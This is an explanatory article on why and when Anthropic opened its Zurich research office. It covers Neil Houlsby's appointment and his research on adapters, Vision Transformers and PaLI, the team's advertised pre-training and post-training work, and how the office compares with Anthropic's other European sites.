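# Anthropic's Zurich office and its research hires from Google DeepMind

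## How Anthropic came to open an office in Zurich

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, runs a small research office in Zurich. It opened the office in late 2024 or early 2025 and hired Neil Houlsby, a researcher and manager at Google DeepMind, to lead it. Google had by then employed engineers in the city for two decades, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own Zurich office in December 2024. Most public information about Anthropic's decision comes from the company, an agency that promotes the region to foreign businesses, and the press.

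Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with other people from OpenAI. Its headquarters are in San Francisco. *Anthropic in Greater Zurich*, a profile by the promotion agency Greater Zurich Area, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, an American legal form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to the profile, Anthropic had raised more than $17 billion, with significant investments from Google and Amazon. Google was therefore helping to finance a company that hired away one of its senior researchers. In *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office*, a Euronews report on Houlsby's appointment, Davies gave Anthropic's valuation as around $60 billion, almost $100 billion below OpenAI's.

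Google DeepMind is Google's main AI research organisation. Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory it already owned, with Google Brain, its in-house machine-learning research group. Google Brain had a team in Zurich. ETH Zurich is a Swiss federal institute of technology and a leading university for computer science. Its sister institute, EPFL, is in Lausanne.

Claude is a large language model, a neural network that its developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The first and largest stage of training is called pre-training. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that word more probable. After an enormous number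 of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is still a poor assistant. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape how the model behaves with users by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for better ones.

A multimodal model handles other kinds of input as well as text, most often images. A common method is to cut a picture into small patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers in the same form the network uses for words, so that it can process pictures and sentences together. Anthropic's job advertisement for Zurich, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training*, describes a growing pre-training team there that works mainly on multimodal capabilities. Few people have experience with multimodal work at large scale, and several of them already lived in Zurich.

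### Zurich as a place to recruit

Anthropic opened an office in Zurich mainly because of Google. Google's Zurich site turned twenty in 2024, and a year-end review by Greater Zurich Area (2024) put its staff at over 5,000 and ranked it among the company's largest research and development hubs outside the United States. Only a fraction of the staff were machine-learning researchers, but they included the Google Brain team, whose members became part of Google DeepMind when Brain and DeepMind merged. Other companies had already recruited from Google for their own Zurich offices. OpenAI chose three computer-vision and machine-learning specialists from Google DeepMind's Zurich office to lead its own, and Apple had hired AI specialists from Google for a "secret European lab" in the city, according to a Financial Times report from earlier in 2024 cited by Greater Zurich Area.

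Swiss universities supply younger researchers. ETH Zurich and EPFL lead AI research in Switzerland, according to Swissinfo's *How US heavyweights can help grow the Swiss AI sector*. Both run centres that try to apply research in fields such as healthcare and robotics, and in 2024 they announced a joint Swiss National AI Institute. That year they also unveiled the supercomputer Alps, which Swissinfo counted among the most advanced in the world. Alps helps with recruitment because researchers who want to work on large models need large machines, and few universities can offer them. People also move from the university to company laboratories within Zurich. For example, Marco Hutter, a professor of robotics at ETH, became a senior director of research at Boston Dynamics' AI institute in the city in 2024.

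Google's neighbours include Meta, IBM, Microsoft, Apple, Huawei, Disney, Boston Dynamics, Nvidia and Sony. The promotion agency says they all have research centres in the Zurich area, which extends beyond the city. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, established itself there around 2022 by buying Animatico, a Swiss start-up. A map from Greater Zurich Area shows more than 185 companies, laboratories and initiatives in AI and robotics.

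*Driving the AI revolution* (2026), a brochure from the agency Greater Zurich Area, cites a 2024 report by the data firm Dealroom that ranks Zurich second in Europe for density of AI talent. This measure favours Zurich because it divides the number of specialists by a fairly small population, and London or Paris may well have more specialists in total. But density may be more useful than the total to a company that wants to fill a small office with experienced people, because it gives some idea of how easily the right people will meet.

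Swiss AI start-ups attracted little investment. Swissinfo quotes a December 2023 report by the media group Startupticker, which found that their median investment was among the lowest of any country and that comparable Israeli companies had attracted ten times as much. A researcher in Zurich therefore had little chance of working on the largest models at a local start-up. Large American employers could offer the computing power and the pay, so another one opening in the city would find candidates.

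### From the first reports to the announcement

The first firm date in the sequence is Wednesday 4 December 2024, when OpenAI announced in a press release that three leading AI researchers would work for it in Zurich, according to the news agency report in Bluewin's *Technology Company behind ChatGPT opens office in Zurich* (2024). Anthropic was mentioned soon afterwards. In *Switzerland is the New AI Valley*, a blog post, Christner, a technology writer living in Switzerland, reproduces a LinkedIn message in which the promotion agency welcomes Anthropic to the region "after news broke" of OpenAI's plans. If the agency meant the news of early December, it wrote the message no earlier than that.

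Swissinfo's report on the two companies dates from the same period, since it mentions OpenAI's three recruits and says the European Union's AI Act came into force earlier that year (it did so in August 2024). The report treats both companies as having already arrived in Zurich. It also quotes Anthropic calling the city a "top hub for research talent", so the company was publicly praising Zurich some weeks before it named anyone to run the office.

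By then Anthropic had also taken legal steps, or was about to. A Swiss limited company doesn't exist until it is entered in the commercial register, the public record of businesses kept by each canton, so registration ordinarily comes before the company signs contracts in its own name. Entrepreneur Loop's *Anthropic Hires Ex-Google AI Expert to Lead New Swiss Office* mentions a "recent registration" and recruitment efforts in Zurich, both before Houlsby's appointment. The article doesn't date the registration, and it is weak evidence because it comes from a business website and cites no source for the claim. Registration in the last weeks of 2024 would fit the other events, but that date is a guess.

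Anthropic formally announced the office on Thursday 13 February 2025, in a European exclusive for Euronews Next, the technology section of the broadcaster Euronews. Houlsby would head the office, the company's third in Europe after London in 2023 and Dublin in 2024. Greater Zurich Area published a longer version of the announcement, which counts Zurich as Anthropic's eighth office worldwide. In both texts Houlsby says that the company is "already building a strong team" in the city and is looking for more researchers and engineers. Recruitment had therefore already begun, and the main news was Houlsby's appointment. The Swiss trade magazine Netzwoche covered the story on 19 February, under a headline about Anthropic opening a Zurich branch. It has since updated the article, which is now titled *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025).

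In April 2025, when Anthropic appointed the former Stripe executive Guillaume Princen as head of its business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it said that it had added a "small research-focused office" in Zurich since the start of the year. The promotion agency had earlier described a larger role for the office. In its article on OpenAI's arrival, it reported Anthropic as saying that Zurich would serve as a hub for its European operations as well as for research. Anthropic's own description is safer for the office in its first months, because the agency did not quote the company directly and Anthropic announced in April that it would create more than 100 new European jobs, mainly in Dublin and London. Later in 2025, Anthropic similarly referred to "our research-focused Zurich office".

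Accounts differ on whether the office opened in November 2024 or early 2025. The earlier date comes from the agency's profile of the office, which opens by noting that the region made headlines in November 2024 when several leading AI companies announced new offices. That sentence is about announcements and gives no date for the opening. Even for the announcements, the month seems approximate, since OpenAI's press release is dated 4 December. According to the same profile, Anthropic named Houlsby "shortly after opening" the office. Together with the company's statement that the office opened in 2025, this puts the opening between 1 January and 13 February 2025. Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026), a Swiss trade report on a lease that Anthropic has reportedly signed for much larger premises, also dates the site to early 2025.

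The two dates probably differ because the promotion agency counts a company from when it commits to Zurich, while Anthropic counted from when it had an office. The agency's review of 2024 listed both OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had "set up shop" in Zurich that year, although OpenAI had only just announced its plans. If this explanation is right, the dates are compatible, and the office itself opened in early 2025.

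### The reasons given

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's official reason in the February announcement. He called Zurich "a global center of excellence for AI research" and "a natural home" for the company to grow in Europe. Houlsby made the same point less formally, saying Switzerland had "long been a centre for super-smart people doing world-class research". Both remarks, like the company's earlier comment on research talent, are about researchers. Companies say similar things about any city where they open a laboratory, so the remarks are limited evidence of how Anthropic chose Zurich.

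Houlsby was more specific when the agency interviewed him for its profile. He said that one can "meet AI researchers over a beer" as long as one stays near ETH Zurich, and he praised the mix of global companies, start-ups and research. He had lived in the region for more than ten years, but the order of events doesn't show whether Anthropic chose Zurich because he already lived there. Anthropic named him after the office had opened, though companies often reach an agreement with a future head of office well before they announce it, and the date when he and Anthropic began to talk isn't in any of the statements.

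Greater Zurich Area, an agency that works to bring companies to the region, adds two reasons of its own, regulation and quality of life. It offers companies free help with the move and says it has assisted more than 1,000. Its texts on Anthropic also serve to advertise the region. Houlsby lends some support to the quality-of-life argument, having told the agency that he loves the outdoor life and cycling around the lake, but he was speaking as a resident. A pleasant city does help an employer attract and keep staff, but Anthropic did not list quality of life among its reasons.

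The evidence that regulation influenced the choice is weaker. The profile credits Switzerland's "thoughtful approach to regulation" with part of the region's AI boom, and the agency's brochure advertises "AI-friendly regulation", but both phrases are the agency's own. Neither Kaplan nor Houlsby mentions regulation in their statements on the office, and neither does the company in its April 2025 announcement. The closest remark there is Princen's, about keeping Anthropic's approach to responsible development in line with Europe's "high expectations", which concerns the whole region and hardly reads as a complaint about its rules. The company had a clear opportunity to make such a complaint in February, when world leaders met in Paris for a summit on AI. Davies notes that the American vice president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against "excessive regulations" in Europe. Anthropic's chief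 executive also issued a statement on the summit, and in the part Davies quotes, he asked for more attention to the technology's security risks.

Outsiders, rather than Anthropic, argued that regulation makes Switzerland attractive to AI companies. Christner writes that these companies "find refuge" there because the country lies outside the European Union. Hans Gersbach, co-director of the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, was more cautious in an interview quoted by Swissinfo. He said that EU rules place very high demands on firms, and that Switzerland would have great opportunities if it managed to write leaner and legally sounder ones. His argument was conditional because the Swiss government had not yet decided how to respond to the EU's AI Act. The communications ministry had yet to deliver its recommendations when Anthropic was preparing its office, so a company could not have known which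 rules would apply in Switzerland.

Moving a few researchers to Zurich would not have released Claude from the EU's AI Act either. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are, and Anthropic had been selling Claude in Europe since May 2024, with the European Parliament and the French railway company SNCF among its users. The Act also largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, so keeping the researchers at Anthropic's existing EU office in Dublin would have added little to what the company had to do.

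## Neil Houlsby's appointment and the research behind it

Neil Houlsby had worked for Google in Zurich for about ten years when Anthropic announced, in February 2025, that he would lead its office there. His last title at Google was Senior Staff Research Scientist and Manager. Before joining Google, he took a PhD in machine learning at the University of Cambridge, where Zoubin Ghahramani and Máté Lengyel supervised him, according to the announcement Greater Zurich Area published.

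Houlsby's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Bayesian active learning and matrix modelling* (2014), is mostly about active learning, which means choosing the examples that a person should label when labels are expensive. His method keeps many plausible versions of a model and selects the example on which their predictions differ most, because labelling it will rule out the most versions. He used it to learn people's preferences, to shorten psychological questionnaires and to measure quantum states with fewer measurements. His doctoral work had little to do with images or large language models. The publications list of the University of Cambridge's machine-learning group also includes a 2013 paper he wrote with Guy Houlsby on estimating how strength varies through layers of ground. Google supported the PhD through its European Doctoral Fellowship, so his connection with the company began before his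 job there.

Davies's figure of "10 years at Google DeepMind" is about right for Houlsby's time at Google as a whole, since he finished his thesis in late 2014. He can have worked under the Google DeepMind name for only about two years, because it dates from 2023. Google Research's *Neil Houlsby*, an older staff profile, lists him as a Senior Research Scientist in the Google Brain team in Zurich, and his papers from 2019 to 2022 give Google Research as his employer. None of these sources gives the month he started at Google.

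The announcement credits Houlsby with more than 60 academic papers and names three lines of work: parameter-efficient fine-tuning, Vision Transformers and the PaLI models. The central papers date from 2019, 2020 and 2022. Newer models have long since passed the scores reported in them, but Houlsby was known for this work when Anthropic hired him.

### Adapters (2019)

In 2019, developers usually prepared a language model for a particular job, such as sorting customer complaints, by fine-tuning, which meant further training all of a pre-trained model on examples of the job. This worked well but produced a complete new copy of the model for every job. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) proposed freezing the pre-trained model and training only small modules added inside it, which they called adapters. They had cloud services in mind, where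 customers bring new tasks one after another.

Houlsby is the first of the paper's eight authors and its corresponding author. The basic idea came from Rebuffi and colleagues, who had introduced adapter modules for image recognition two years earlier. According to the survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), the "Houlsby adapter" was the first to transfer a pre-trained model to new language tasks.

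The model in the experiments was BERT, a language model from Google. BERT is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of *d* numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Houlsby and colleagues put one adapter after each part. An adapter takes a list of *d* numbers and does four things:

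1. It multiplies the list by a matrix that shrinks it to *m* numbers, where *m* is much smaller than *d*.
2. It applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the *m* numbers.
3. It multiplies the result by a second matrix, which expands it to *d* numbers again.
4. It adds these *d* numbers to the original list.

The first matrix has *md* weights, and step 1 also adds *m* constants. Step 3 uses another *md* weights and *d* constants, for a total of 2*md* + *d* + *m* parameters. In the larger version of BERT, *d* is 1024, so an adapter with *m* = 64 has 2 × 64 × 1024 + 1024 + 64 = 132,160 parameters, while a full 1024 × 1024 matrix would have more than a million.

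The paper gives the formula as the number of parameters added "per layer", but the formula counts only one adapter, and each of BERT's 24 layers gets two. The 48 adapters add about 6.3 million parameters, or 1.9% of the model's 330 million. Houlsby and colleagues give 2.1% for adapters of this size. They also trained the model's normalisation values and final classification layer for each task, which the formula leaves out.

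Step 4 matters most at the start of training. The initial weights are tiny random numbers, so steps 1 to 3 produce almost nothing at first, and the original list passes through nearly unchanged. The network therefore starts out behaving like the original BERT, and training gradually changes its behavior. Performance fell when the initial weights were too large.

Houlsby and colleagues tested adapters on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning averaged 80.4 over nine tasks. Adapters averaged 80.0 with 3.6% as many trained parameters per task when *m* was set to 8, 64 or 256 depending on the task. With *m* fixed at 64, the average was 79.6. One BERT with nine sets of adapters takes up 1.3 times the space of BERT alone, compared with nine times for nine fully fine-tuned models.

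A gap of 0.4 points is too small to reveal much about which method is more accurate. Adapters did better than full fine-tuning on some tasks and worse on others, and because training was unstable, Houlsby and colleagues ran it five times and kept the model that did best on validation data. The comparison with partial fine-tuning is more convincing. On MNLI, one of the sentence-pair tests, training only the top layer of the smaller BERT adjusted about 9 million parameters and reached 77.8% accuracy. Adapters with about 2 million parameters reached 83.7%, close to the 84.4% of full fine-tuning. So the method worked more because the new parameters were placed throughout the network than because of how many there were.

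They also removed adapters from a trained model to find out which ones mattered. Removing them from any single layer lowered the score by at most 2%, but without any adapters the model scored 37% on MNLI, no better than always giving the most common answer. Adapters in the lowest layers hardly mattered. Pfeiffer and colleagues later found that one adapter per layer, after the feed-forward part, did about as well as two. Adapters are still in use, and *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) calls them "a widely adopted solution" for fine-tuning language models with few trainable parameters.

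### The Vision Transformer (2020)

By 2020, Transformers dominated language processing, but the best image-recognition systems were still convolutional networks. These slide small filters across a picture, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Transformers lack these built-in assumptions. They also need a lot of computation to process pixels directly, because attention compares every element of the input with every other. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so attention would require about 2.5 billion comparisons each time it ran.

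In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) reduced the number of comparisons by giving the Transformer patches of the picture instead of pixels. A picture of height *H* and width *W*, cut into square patches with sides of *P* pixels, gives *N* = *HW*/*P*² patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches, which require about 38,000 comparisons.

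Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 768 numbers. The network multiplies this list by a trained matrix to get a list of the length it uses internally. It then adds a second trained list that depends on the patch's position, because otherwise it would have no information about where each patch belongs in the picture. In one test, accuracy was about 64% with these position lists and 61% without them. The network puts one extra list in front of the 196 patch lists and passes all 197 through an ordinary Transformer. The Transformer adds information from the patches to the extra list, and a small classifier then uses that list to name what is in the picture.

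How well this worked depended on the amount of pre-training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained models of several sizes on three collections of labelled pictures, then fine-tuned and tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the percentage of photographs each model classified correctly.

| Pre-training data | Pictures | Base (86 million parameters) | Large (307 million) | Huge (632 million) |
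|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9 | 76.5 | not given |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2 | 87.1 | 88.0 |

On the smallest dataset, the Large model did worse than the Base model, and both did worse than comparable convolutional networks. The Base model gained almost nothing when the data grew from 14 million images to 303 million, but the larger models kept improving. A second experiment used random subsets of JFT-300M, so differences in the kind of image could not explain the results. With 9 million images, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed a similar amount of computation, and with 90 million or more it did better. The built-in assumptions of convolutional networks help when data is scarce, but a Transformer can learn the same regularities from enough images.

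At a higher picture resolution, the Huge model reached 88.55% accuracy. The best convolutional network with the same pre-training data reached 87.54% and took about four times as much computing to pre-train. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cautioned that other training choices also affect how much computing is needed. In a more controlled comparison, Vision Transformers needed between a half and a quarter of the computing for the same accuracy. Outsiders could not easily repeat the strongest results because JFT-300M was Google's in-house collection, though the Large model also did well with public data.

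Houlsby is the last of the paper's twelve listed authors. He is one of six credited with equal technical contributions, and he and Dosovitskiy share credit for advising. Three of the other four in that group later left for OpenAI's Zurich office. The team did the work in Berlin, Zurich and Amsterdam. Vision Transformers are still a common way to get images into a language model, and Google's open model Gemma 3, released in March 2025, uses one.

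### PaLI (2022)

A Vision Transformer that classifies pictures can only choose from a fixed list of names. To describe a picture or answer a question about it, a system also has to produce language. In *PaLI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) built such a system by joining two networks that Google had already trained separately, which avoided much of the training needed to start from scratch.

The image half of PaLI is a Vision Transformer, and PaLI keeps its output for every patch instead of reducing the picture to one list of numbers. The language half is mT5, a multilingual model whose encoder processes the input and whose decoder writes the output. The patch outputs go into the encoder as if they were words, together with a written instruction or question, and the decoder writes the answer. Every task, such as describing a photograph, reading a sign or naming an object, has this form,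 so PaLI needs no separate part for each.

Chen and colleagues built PaLI in three sizes. The smallest, PaLI-3B, combines a 1-billion-parameter language model with a 1.8-billion-parameter image encoder. PaLI-15B uses the same image encoder with a 13-billion-parameter language model. For PaLI-17B they trained a new 4-billion-parameter image encoder, at the time the largest plain Vision Transformer. They collected 10 billion images with texts in more than 100 languages from the web, but trained on only the best-matching tenth of the image-text pairs. For most of the training they froze the image encoder and adjusted only the language model. They then briefly trained PaLI-17B further on higher-resolution images, adjusting both parts.

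PaLI-17B set records on several tests of the time. On COCO, it scored 149.1 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely a model's captions match those written by people. The previous best comparable result was 147.6. It answered 84.3% of the questions in VQAv2, a large set of questions about pictures, against 84.0% for the best earlier model. That model chose from a fixed list of answers, while PaLI had to write its own, so the small lead understates the difference. The gains were much larger outside English. In a test of captions in 35 languages, it averaged 53.6, compared with 28.9 for an earlier model. On NoCaps, a caption test with less familiar objects, it finished slightly behind a rival from Microsoft.

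The comparison between sizes was probably more useful to other developers than the records. Adding about 2 billion parameters to the image half raised the average over seven tests by 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3.1 points gained by adding 12 billion to the language half. Developers of such systems then usually put most of the parameters into language. Flamingo, another large model from 2022, had 80 billion parameters in total but only 435 million in its image encoder. The enlarged image half was barely better than the smaller version at classifying ImageNet pictures, so a developer who tested it only on classification would have concluded that the extra size was wasted.

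Houlsby is the second-to-last of 29 authors. In machine learning, the last authors listed are usually senior researchers who guided the project, but the paper doesn't list individual contributions, and his share is less clear than for the other two. Gemma 3 still uses the same basic arrangement, passing the output of an image encoder to a language model, although its language model has only a decoder.

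### Whether Anthropic hired Houlsby for this expertise

Anthropic probably hired Houlsby partly for his work on images and language. The best evidence is his statement in the announcement that the Zurich team was "working on further developing multimodal capabilities for Claude's LLM training". He had done closely related work at Google on PaLI, a multimodal model, and on the Vision Transformer, which processes PaLI's images. The team's job advertisements also emphasize multimodal work. His work on adapters is a less likely reason, because they adapt a finished model by training a small number of added parameters, and the Zurich team works on pre-training.

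Others described the team's aims more broadly. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that Houlsby would build a team for "core technical challenges in safe, and responsible ML and AI". The promotion agency's profile of the office also describes the focus as the safe and responsible development of large models. These descriptions are consistent with Houlsby's but would fit almost any research team at Anthropic. Houlsby, who runs the team, gave the most specific description.

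Houlsby had more to offer than expertise in multimodal models. Kaplan called him "a world-class researcher and a great manager", and an office that has to hire most of its staff needs a good manager at least as much as a good researcher. His research also went beyond the three lines in the announcement, into areas that could be useful to a company that trains very large models. At Google he co-wrote a paper on pre-training methods for language models of up to 20 billion parameters. An index of computer-science authors lists at least 77 papers under his name, including 2024 papers on PaliGemma, a small model for images and text, and on the medical abilities of Google's Gemini models. The latest, from February 2025, is about how compressing a model affects the way its performance grows with size.

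There is no such evidence that Claude uses the methods themselves. The announcement lists them as Houlsby's achievements but doesn't connect them with Claude's design. His statements about the team don't make that connection either, nor does the April 2025 text in which Anthropic called him an "AI scientist" and described the office in half a sentence. Houlsby also joined work that was already under way. Claude had been able to process images since March 2024, almost a year before his appointment, and he spoke of "further developing" its multimodal capabilities.

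Anthropic could have used these methods without hiring Houlsby, since Google had published all three papers and the code for adapters and the Vision Transformer was public. Hiring him gave Anthropic someone who had spent years training such models and could judge which ideas were worth trying at a much larger scale.

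## What the Zurich team does and how it fits among Anthropic's European offices

The most detailed public account of the Zurich team's work is in Anthropic's job advertisements. One is for the pre-training team and its multimodal work. A later one is for a post-training role, working directly on the versions of Claude that customers use.

### The work in the advertisements

Two of the six sample projects Anthropic lists for the pre-training job concern network design. One is to make new attention mechanisms run faster, and the other is to propose variants of the Transformer and compare their performance. Attention requires especially heavy computation for pictures because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches, so ten pictures in one conversation need a hundred times as many comparisons as one. Faster attention would therefore be particularly useful to a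 multimodal team.

In three more projects, staff prepare very large training datasets, spread training jobs over thousands of accelerators (the specialised chips that do the calculations) and plan for hardware failures. The chips have to keep exchanging results, so one broken chip can hold up all the others. Failures are also frequent at this scale. If each of 10,000 chips broke down once in five years on average, one would fail roughly every four hours. The usual remedy is to save the half-trained network at regular intervals and restart from the latest copy. The sixth project is to build interactive displays of a model's internals, showing, for example, which parts of the input its attention draws on.

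None of the six mentions images, video or sound. Anthropic may have used one list for pre-training jobs in several cities, so Houlsby's statement that the team was developing Claude's multimodal capabilities is better evidence of its focus. The list shows that much of the work is engineering. Anthropic wanted people with experience of large machine-learning systems and welcomed applicants anywhere between engineer and researcher. It preferred a master's degree or doctorate but required only a bachelor's.

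The later advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training*, is for someone to take pre-trained models through every stage of post-training and deliver the finished Claude models. It names two methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model is then trained to give answers that score higher with that network. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, replaces much of the human judgement with a written list of principles. The model uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and an AI model also judges which of two answers follows them better.

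The engineer would also build the pipelines for these methods, measure the results and find the causes of unwanted model behavior. Anthropic warns applicants that they may have to respond to incidents at short notice, including at weekends, and it prefers senior engineers who have worked on frontier systems. The job differs from the research described when the office opened because a mistake could reach customers within days.

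The two job advertisements are good evidence of what Anthropic wanted to hire for when it wrote them, but they don't show whether anyone got the jobs, how the team divides its time or whether its plans later changed. In both, Anthropic says it works as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". People in Zurich therefore probably contribute parts of models that colleagues in several cities build together, and an outsider could not easily tell which parts are theirs.

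In its announcements about its European offices, Anthropic credits no paper, model or feature to Zurich. Secrecy is probably part of the reason. In a 2023 essay on its approach to safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress across the field. Pre-training research mostly aims to make models more capable, so the team could have done a lot of work without publishing anything.

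### Capability work at a safety-focused company

Most of the advertised pre-training work makes models more capable or cheaper to train. Faster attention and better protection against hardware failures would help any developer, whatever its attitude to safety. The main exception is the displays of a model's internals, which researchers can use to investigate why a model behaves as it does. Post-training serves both capability and safety, since engineers can use the same methods to teach a model to write better code and to refuse to help with a weapon.

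Anthropic defended this combination in the 2023 essay, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models and that some safety methods work only on them. Constitutional AI is one such method, since a weak model is bad at criticising its own answers. On this view, researchers who want to make powerful models safe need access to them, and a company that builds its own doesn't have to rely on a competitor.

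Critics reply that each more capable model pushes competitors to build a better one, which leaves everyone less time to make the technology safe. The activist Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025, accused the company and its competitors of racing to build more powerful systems. A year later, Koopman (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* that one of Anthropic's own researchers had resigned on safety grounds and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". The next day, Koopman reported in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* (2026) that Anthropic had defended its safety record.

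Anthropic has since delayed the development of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to Moneycab's *Anthropic verzögert KI-Modell um "mindestens sechs Wochen"* (2026). This counts against the idea that Anthropic always puts speed first. But the delay is short and affects only one model, and Anthropic may still be pushing its competitors to move faster.

Much of the disagreement depends on what competitors would do without Anthropic. If they would advance just as quickly, then leaving the field would end Anthropic's safety research on frontier models and give the world almost no extra time. If Anthropic's models push them to move faster, then its capability research leaves its safety researchers with less of the time they need. Nobody can observe the world in which Anthropic stayed out, so both sides have to rely on judgement.

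Anthropic's argument supports some of the Zurich work better than the rest. Safety researchers need a model near the frontier to study, but they don't obviously need one that is ahead of every competitor's, and much of the advertised pre-training research would help Anthropic get ahead. A lead would also help fund the safety research, because customers tend to pay for the best model. But that is a weaker reason, since any AI company could use it to justify almost any improvement to its products.

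### Zurich among the European offices

Most of Anthropic's safety researchers in Europe probably work in London. According to TahawulTech's *Anthropic AI plans UK expansion*, Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the northern part of the Europe, Middle East and Africa region, wrote on LinkedIn that London had more than 200 employees, including around 60 AI safety researchers. IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) gives the same numbers but calls the 60 "AI researchers", which could include people who work on capabilities. White's wording is closer to the source, though a company may count safety researchers generously.

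In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new London office for about 800 people. According to CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic* (2026), the office is at 1 Triton Square, near Euston station, and its space of about 14,700 square metres is substantially more than 800 people need.

Dublin was Anthropic's first office in the European Union (The Irish Times, 2025). In early 2026 the company announced that it would expand its space there sixfold, to about 1,950 square metres, and add 200 employees in engineering, sales, finance, legal and compliance, and operations (Engineers Ireland). Dublin thus handles much of the administration and some of the engineering.

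The newer offices are mainly for business. Anthropic (2025) announced plans for Paris and Munich on 7 November, describing them as hubs for "commercial growth, policy collaboration, and partnership development". The company's annualised revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in twelve months. Anthropic (2026) announced Milan, its sixth European office, on 27 May, when its customers already included the insurer Generali and the tyre maker Pirelli. Pollina (2026) reported that the Milan staff would begin with sales, marketing and technical support for clients, and that Anthropic would also have policy staff in Italy.

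| Office | Opened or announced | Reported size | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 2023 | More than 200 staff in April 2026; new office for about 800 | Research, including safety, and sales |
| Dublin | 2024 | 200 more staff planned in early 2026 | Engineering, sales and administration |
| Zurich | Early 2025 | About 20 people in AI development in November 2026 | Pre-training and post-training |
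| Paris | Announced November 2025 | Not given | Sales, policy and partnerships |
| Munich | Announced November 2025 | Not given | Sales, policy and partnerships |
| Milan | May 2026 | Not given | Sales, marketing and technical support |

Zurich is the only one of the six offices that Anthropic set up mainly for research. London has about three times as many safety researchers as Zurich has people in AI development, but it also runs sales for much of northern Europe. Anthropic had few staff in the region when Zurich opened. Tech.eu's *US AI firm Anthropic beefs up European presence, creating 100-plus new roles* (2025) put the combined staff of London, Dublin and Zurich at around 75 in April 2025, plus a few remote workers. In November 2025, Anthropic said its EMEA workforce had tripled within a year.

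### Signs of commercial work in Zurich

In 2026 Anthropic also began recruiting for customer-facing work in Zurich. *Solutions Architect, Applied AI* advertises a pre-sales job for a technical adviser who shows large companies how they could use Claude before they commit to buying it. The adviser works with the sales staff, helps customers fit Claude into their existing software and designs tests of how well it does their tasks. Applicants need native or near-native German and French as well as fluent English. Anthropic probably had the whole Swiss market in mind, since someone who sold only to Zurich's banks and insurers would hardly need French.

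Bilanz's *So will Anthropic die Schweiz erobern* (2026) describes a wider campaign to win Swiss users, which involves ambassadors, exclusive events, free tokens (credit for using the models) and a subsidiary of Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company. The article opens at "Claude Code for Scale", an event named after Anthropic's programming tool and held in Zurich on 1 June. Researchers, young entrepreneurs, lawyers and the technology chiefs of Swiss companies attended.

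"Research-focused" is still a fair description of the Zurich office, since one advertisement and a series of events don't make it a sales office. A company can hold events in a city where it has no sales staff, and in November 2025 Anthropic planned to put Switzerland under a regional head who would also cover Germany, Austria and Central and Eastern Europe. But the solutions architect would have to spend at least a quarter of the time in an Anthropic office, and the one in Zurich is the obvious choice. If Anthropic filled the job, the work there is no longer only research.

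### Headcount and the Fraumünsterpost lease

In November 2026 the Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger reported that Anthropic had rented about 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, a former main post office on the river Limmat. The building opened in 1898, and the Swiss postal service left it at the end of 2016. Inside IT reported that the owner, Swiss Prime Site, is renovating it to provide about 6,100 square metres of offices on five floors. The reported lease would cover roughly two-fifths of that space. The offices should be ready in the first half of 2027.

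The evidence for the lease is stronger than the evidence that Anthropic is the tenant. Early in November the property firm Colliers announced that it had let about 2,500 square metres in the building to an unnamed international technology company. The Tages-Anzeiger identified the company as Anthropic, citing unnamed people familiar with the letting, and Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. The two accounts agree on the building, the area and the industry, but the newspaper may have taken those details from Colliers' earlier announcement. Only the unnamed sources connect them with Anthropic. Conzett (2026) was rightly cautious in attributing the news to a media report in the headline, *Anthropic baut Zürcher Standort laut Bericht deutlich aus*.

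The widely repeated rent of two million francs a year is an estimate, and nobody has published the actual rent. Colliers was offering smaller areas in the building for 800 francs per square metre a year, which comes to two million for 2,500 square metres. A tenant that takes a large area often negotiates a lower price.

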